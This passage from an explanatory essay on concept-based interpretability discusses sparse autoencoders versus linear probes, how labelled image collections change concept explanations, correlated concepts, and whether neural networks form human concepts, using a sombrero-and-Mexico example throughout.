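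A convincing explanation can do harm. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that explanations based on rules and examples often made people rely more on an AI system's predictions, including wrong ones. The finding isn't about concept explanations, but one such as "both belong with Mexico" could easily have the same effect.

### Finding something nobody was looking for

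Concept methods can also reveal patterns that nobody thought to test, as SemanticLens did with the palm trees that help a classifier recognise oxen. In 2025, Rajiv Movva and colleagues looked for such patterns in collections of text by training a sparse autoencoder on text embeddings. They selected latents whose activations predict an outcome, such as how many readers click on a headline. A language model then described each latent, and the researchers tested whether the descriptions predicted the outcome in new texts. This gave them roughly twice as many statistically significant findings as earlier methods. The findings are hypotheses about what is associated with clicks, and showing what causes clicks would take an experiment with edited headlines.

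When the concept is already known, a plain linear probe usually does at least as well as an SAE at detecting it. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two on 113 datasets in 2025, including tests with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. Probes trained on SAE latents won on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. The SAEs helped find flaws in the datasets, but simpler methods could find them too.

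A team at Google DeepMind got a similar result in March 2025 when it tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on prompts unlike those in training. Probes restricted to a few SAE latents did clearly worse on those unfamiliar prompts, and the team decided to give SAE research a lower priority. Kenny Peng and colleagues, including Movva, argued the same year that these results are compatible with SAEs' successes, because SAEs are good at discovering unknown concepts but poor at acting on known ones.

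This also seems right to me for explaining neighbours. A probe is enough if we already suspect that the shared concept is Mexico, but an SAE is more likely to be worth the effort if we have no idea why two classes are close.

### The explanation changes with the pictures

Concept methods need pictures labelled with concepts, and these are rarely the pictures the network was trained on. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier twice, once using ADE20k and once using Pascal, two collections of labelled photographs. The concepts that best predicted the class "hockey arena" included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink" with ADE20k, but were "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. For "corn field", the explanation from Pascal included "dog", while the one from ADE20k didn't.

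They also used each collection to name 123 of the network's neurons, and 60 of them received very different names. One was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. This is probably partly because concepts appear more often in one collection than in the other. Dogs, for example, are in 12% of the Pascal pictures but 0.5% of the ADE20k pictures. If our labelled pictures of Mexico came from one collection of festival photographs, the explanation for sombreros would probably involve festivals, whatever the network had learned.

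The two collections also produced different concept vectors. Across 32 concepts that could be detected well in both, the average cosine between a concept's two vectors was below 0.1. If the two vectors for Mexico have a cosine of 0.1, erasing one removes only 1% of the squared length of the other. Two researchers using different collections could therefore both erase "Mexico" from the same network and get different results.

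Two vectors can have a low cosine and still detect the same thing. If pictures vary only along the first coordinate of a two-dimensional space and the second is always zero, the vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3) give every picture the same score, even though their cosine is −0.8. To test whether two vectors for Mexico detect the same thing, we should apply each to the pictures used for the other and compare the scores.

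### A detector can respond to the wrong thing

A concept detector can also be accurate by relying on something other than the concept itself. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher studied concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of concepts and then use only these predictions to choose a class. They trained the concept part of such a model on photographs of 200 bird species, then edited the bill out of a picture. The model still confidently predicted the missing bill's colour, length and shape. When they removed the whole head, it still predicted two of these three concepts.

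One likely reason is that the usual version of this dataset gives all birds of a species the same concept labels. A network can then recognise the species from the feathers and infer the bill. In the same way, it might recognise a sombrero by its brim and infer "Mexico". A detector for Mexico would respond correctly to every sombrero, even though the network would infer Mexico only after recognising the hat.

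To study the effect under controlled conditions, Heidemann and colleagues generated pictures of six kinds of three-dimensional shape and varied how often a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles) appeared together. They trained networks on these pictures and tested them on pictures in which the two shapes appeared independently. The networks always detected the torus well, but their accuracy on the icosphere dropped once the correlation in training reached about 0.9, or at lower correlations when there was less training data. When the two shapes always appeared together in training, accuracy was 99.5% for the torus and 43.1% for the icosphere, which is worse than chance. The networks had apparently learned the easier shape and used it to predict the other.

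One suggested way to check whether a concept detector is responding to a different concept is to compare its accuracy on pictures that contain both concepts or neither with its accuracy on pictures that contain only one. For a Mexico detector that might respond to hats, the second group would include berets and Mexican dishes. But this comparison can miss a problem. In a dataset of traffic signs, accuracy for the digit "1" was similar in both groups, yet erasing the "1" from pictures hardly changed the prediction. Erasing the digit "2" changed the predictions for both digits.

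Training a separate network for each concept and giving more weight to pictures with only one of two correlated concepts produced promising first results. But the weighting works only if such pictures exist, and few photographs show a sombrero without any tie to Mexico.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that concepts were often harder to detect than the classes they are used to explain, which is another reason to doubt that a network recognises the concepts first. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet", "shower" and "bathtub" suggests that the network detects these objects and uses them to classify the room. They measured how well classifiers could detect each concept, using an average precision score that corrects for how common the concept is. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while "toilet" scored 39.9%, "shower" 18.8% and "bathtub" 11.1%. The median score was 7.6% for all concepts in a widely used collection,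 compared with 37.5% for the scene classes.

The comparison favours the classes, because the network was trained to recognise scenes, whereas the concept detectors were linear classifiers built on another network's features, so it doesn't prove that the network ignores bathtubs. But "Mexico" is surely harder to recognise in a photograph than "sombrero", so the explanation "the network sees Mexico and therefore predicts sombrero" may have the order backwards. The embeddings could still be close because of Mexico if the network infers the country in the layer we examine.

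### The right concept may be missing

A method that chooses from a fixed list of concepts always has a best match, even if every concept on the list is wrong. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, compares this to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument, which says that the best available hypothesis may still be false because the true one may not be among those available. We saw this when the word "bridge" was removed from the vocabulary and a latent for bridges was named "prague".

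A longer list helps, but somebody has to label the examples. Kumar (2026) notes in *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* that this is costly and subjective. People could also look at the pictures and choose any name they like, but Räz objects that the same part of a picture fits many descriptions. Where people see an aeroplane, the network may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. The philosopher W. V. Quine described a similar problem, arguing that pointing at examples can't settle what a word refers to.

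More examples can rule out some alternative explanations. If all the basketballs in our pictures are orange and nothing else is, a vector for "basketball" could also represent "orange". We can check by adding pictures of orange fruit. The same approach works for "Mexico" and "sunny". But it can't rule out explanations nobody has thought of, such as a pattern in the weave of straw hats that happens to resemble a Chihuahua's coat.

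Räz recommends using several methods with different weaknesses and trusting a concept more if they all find it. This works only to the extent that the methods are independent. If a probe, a TCAV test and an erasure experiment all use the same 200 pictures of Mexico, any flaw in those pictures will affect all three. Räz also suggests testing the methods on artificial pictures with known intermediate concepts, as Heidemann and colleagues did with shapes.

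### One adjective can switch off half the latents

If shared SAE latents explain why two words are close, those latents should stay active when we describe the same things in slightly more detail. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the word "yellow" should add latents without removing those for "shovel". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* (August 2026) with 200 nouns and up to five adjectives for each. They put each phrase in the sentence "This is a …" and recorded which latents were active on the noun.

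When adjectives were added, typically between 20% and 60% of the noun's original latents were no longer active, and the share grew with the number of adjectives. The pattern was similar in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters and for several SAE designs. Suppose a latent for Mexico has a 40% chance of disappearing from each phrase. If the disappearances are independent, the chance that it stays active for both "old sombrero" and "small Chihuahua" is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%.

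Counting active latents may exaggerate the instability, because a weakly active latent that disappears counts as much as a strong one. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active in an earlier layer, so the model had not necessarily lost the information. In experiments with artificial vectors, large enough SAEs mostly kept the old latents when the researchers added a new feature. So the instability isn't inevitable, but it appeared in every family of real models the researchers examined.

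They also measured the similarity of two words by the Jaccard index of their active latents, and checked whether words from one category, such as birds, formed a group. The groups matched human categories no better than groups based on cosine similarity. Within a category, the index was practically unrelated to people's judgments of how typical each member is, such as a robin or a penguin among birds. So a list of shared latents is easier to read than a cosine, but that doesn't make it closer to how people group things.

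I would therefore want to see a shared latent in many descriptions of both things before using it as an explanation. How much it contributes to the dot product is also more informative than whether it is active.

### Should a network form human concepts at all?

So far, we have assumed that there is a right name to be found. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, questions an argument often behind this assumption, that networks must have developed human concepts because they can now do tasks people use concepts for, such as sorting pictures and writing texts. Most tasks have more than one solution, so a network could do the same task without the same concepts. To distinguish sweaters from shoes, it could use their shape, the presence of laces, a texture that people ignore, or the background.

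Some evidence suggests that networks learn more than coincidental patterns in their training data. Researchers routinely adapt a network trained for one task to another with little new data, which would fail if the network had learned only coincidental patterns. But networks may also learn patterns that predict the class and that people don't use. A change too small for people to notice can make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon, and Freiesleben cites work by Ilyas and colleagues that attributes such errors to these patterns. He concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts.

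Freiesleben proposes that part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active for examples of the concept, and if removing or changing it removes or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. He finds that single neurons rarely meet both conditions. In one well-known study, a neuron could count as matching a concept if the overlap between the region that activated it and the region people had labelled was just 4% of their combined area (a Jaccard index of 0.04). Up to 37 neurons in one network matched "airplane". In follow-up work, removing such neurons reduced accuracy on the affected class by about 8% on average, though in one case by 50%.

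This is a good argument against naming individual neurons, but it is much weaker against naming directions that combine many neurons, which Fong and Vedaldi found represent most concepts better than single neurons do. Freiesleben's conditions apply to any part of a model, including a direction, so a vector for Mexico could still meet them.

Whether a network that passes has the concept "Mexico" depends on what having a concept requires. Räz treats having a concept as an ability that doesn't require consciousness or mental states. He distinguishes a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, from its meaning, which includes its relations to other concepts. If a network's activations separate cats from other things, that shows it has the extension of "cat". To have some of the meaning, it must also represent relations, such as that cats are animals and usually have fur.

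An image classifier might separate Mexican street scenes from French ones without representing that Mexico is a country. It would then capture at best part of the extension of the concept "Mexico". A language model that can relate Mexico to its capital, food and language captures much more of the concept's meaning. So "Mexico" can be an accurate name for a vector in the language model but overstate what a vector in the classifier represents, even if a probe is equally accurate in both.

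There are also strong reasons to expect human concepts in networks. Räz points out that a network trained to recognise cats and dogs can use features such as fur and paws for both. Sharing features saves space and helps the network recognise new pictures. Networks trained to recognise airfields and hangars appear to have learned to detect aeroplanes without any aeroplane labels. Chris Olah and colleagues have argued from examples like these that some concepts are necessary for a task and will appear in any network that learns it.

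Training data make this more plausible. People chose what to photograph and which classes to distinguish, and their captions and articles often mention countries, so representing countries helps a network predict those words. Swapping countries in Gemma also changed its answers as predicted, which is hard to dismiss as human imagination. But the argument is stronger for language models than for image classifiers, where representing countries helps only if it distinguishes the classes.

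Lewis Smith, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind, accepts much of this case. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), he argues there is good evidence that networks represent many things as directions. He doubts that they represent everything this way, or that each direction has a single meaning people can understand by itself.

One of his reasons is that the world has no fixed list of simple concepts. A network might represent coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes. An SAE with more latents could instead learn nine latents, one for each combination, such as "red circle". These would be more precise, but they would hide how the network builds the combinations from colours and shapes. "Mexico" could similarly be one concept or a combination of places, foods and customs.

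Another reason is that some directions may make sense only as part of a computation. A program that repeats an operation five times needs a counter, but no property of its input or output corresponds to the counter. Looking at the texts that most strongly activate such a direction would be a poor way to understand it.

His most radical reason is that a system can represent something without storing it in any one place, an idea he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called it tacit representation. A chess program can choose a move because a long search found better positions after it, without containing any statement of why the move is better. A network might likewise treat Mexican things alike through hundreds of separate tendencies, with no component for Mexico.

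Smith thinks looking for features can still be useful. If we want to know whether a model represents a particular worrying idea, finding one direction for it can be enough. He objects to the hope of listing every feature and then declaring the model safe. In a later review of *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, he wrote that he should have been more confident and said the hypothesis is wrong.

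His doubt applies more to claims about how a network reaches its answers than to claims about why two vectors are close. The cosine depends only on the vectors, so whatever makes them close must be in their coordinates, even if it consists of many small parts. Suppose sombreros and Chihuahuas share a hundred weak components, such as ones for market stalls, desert plants and Spanish signs. "Mexico" would be a fair summary of what they share, but removing any one component would hardly change the cosine, and a search for a single Mexico latent would find nothing.
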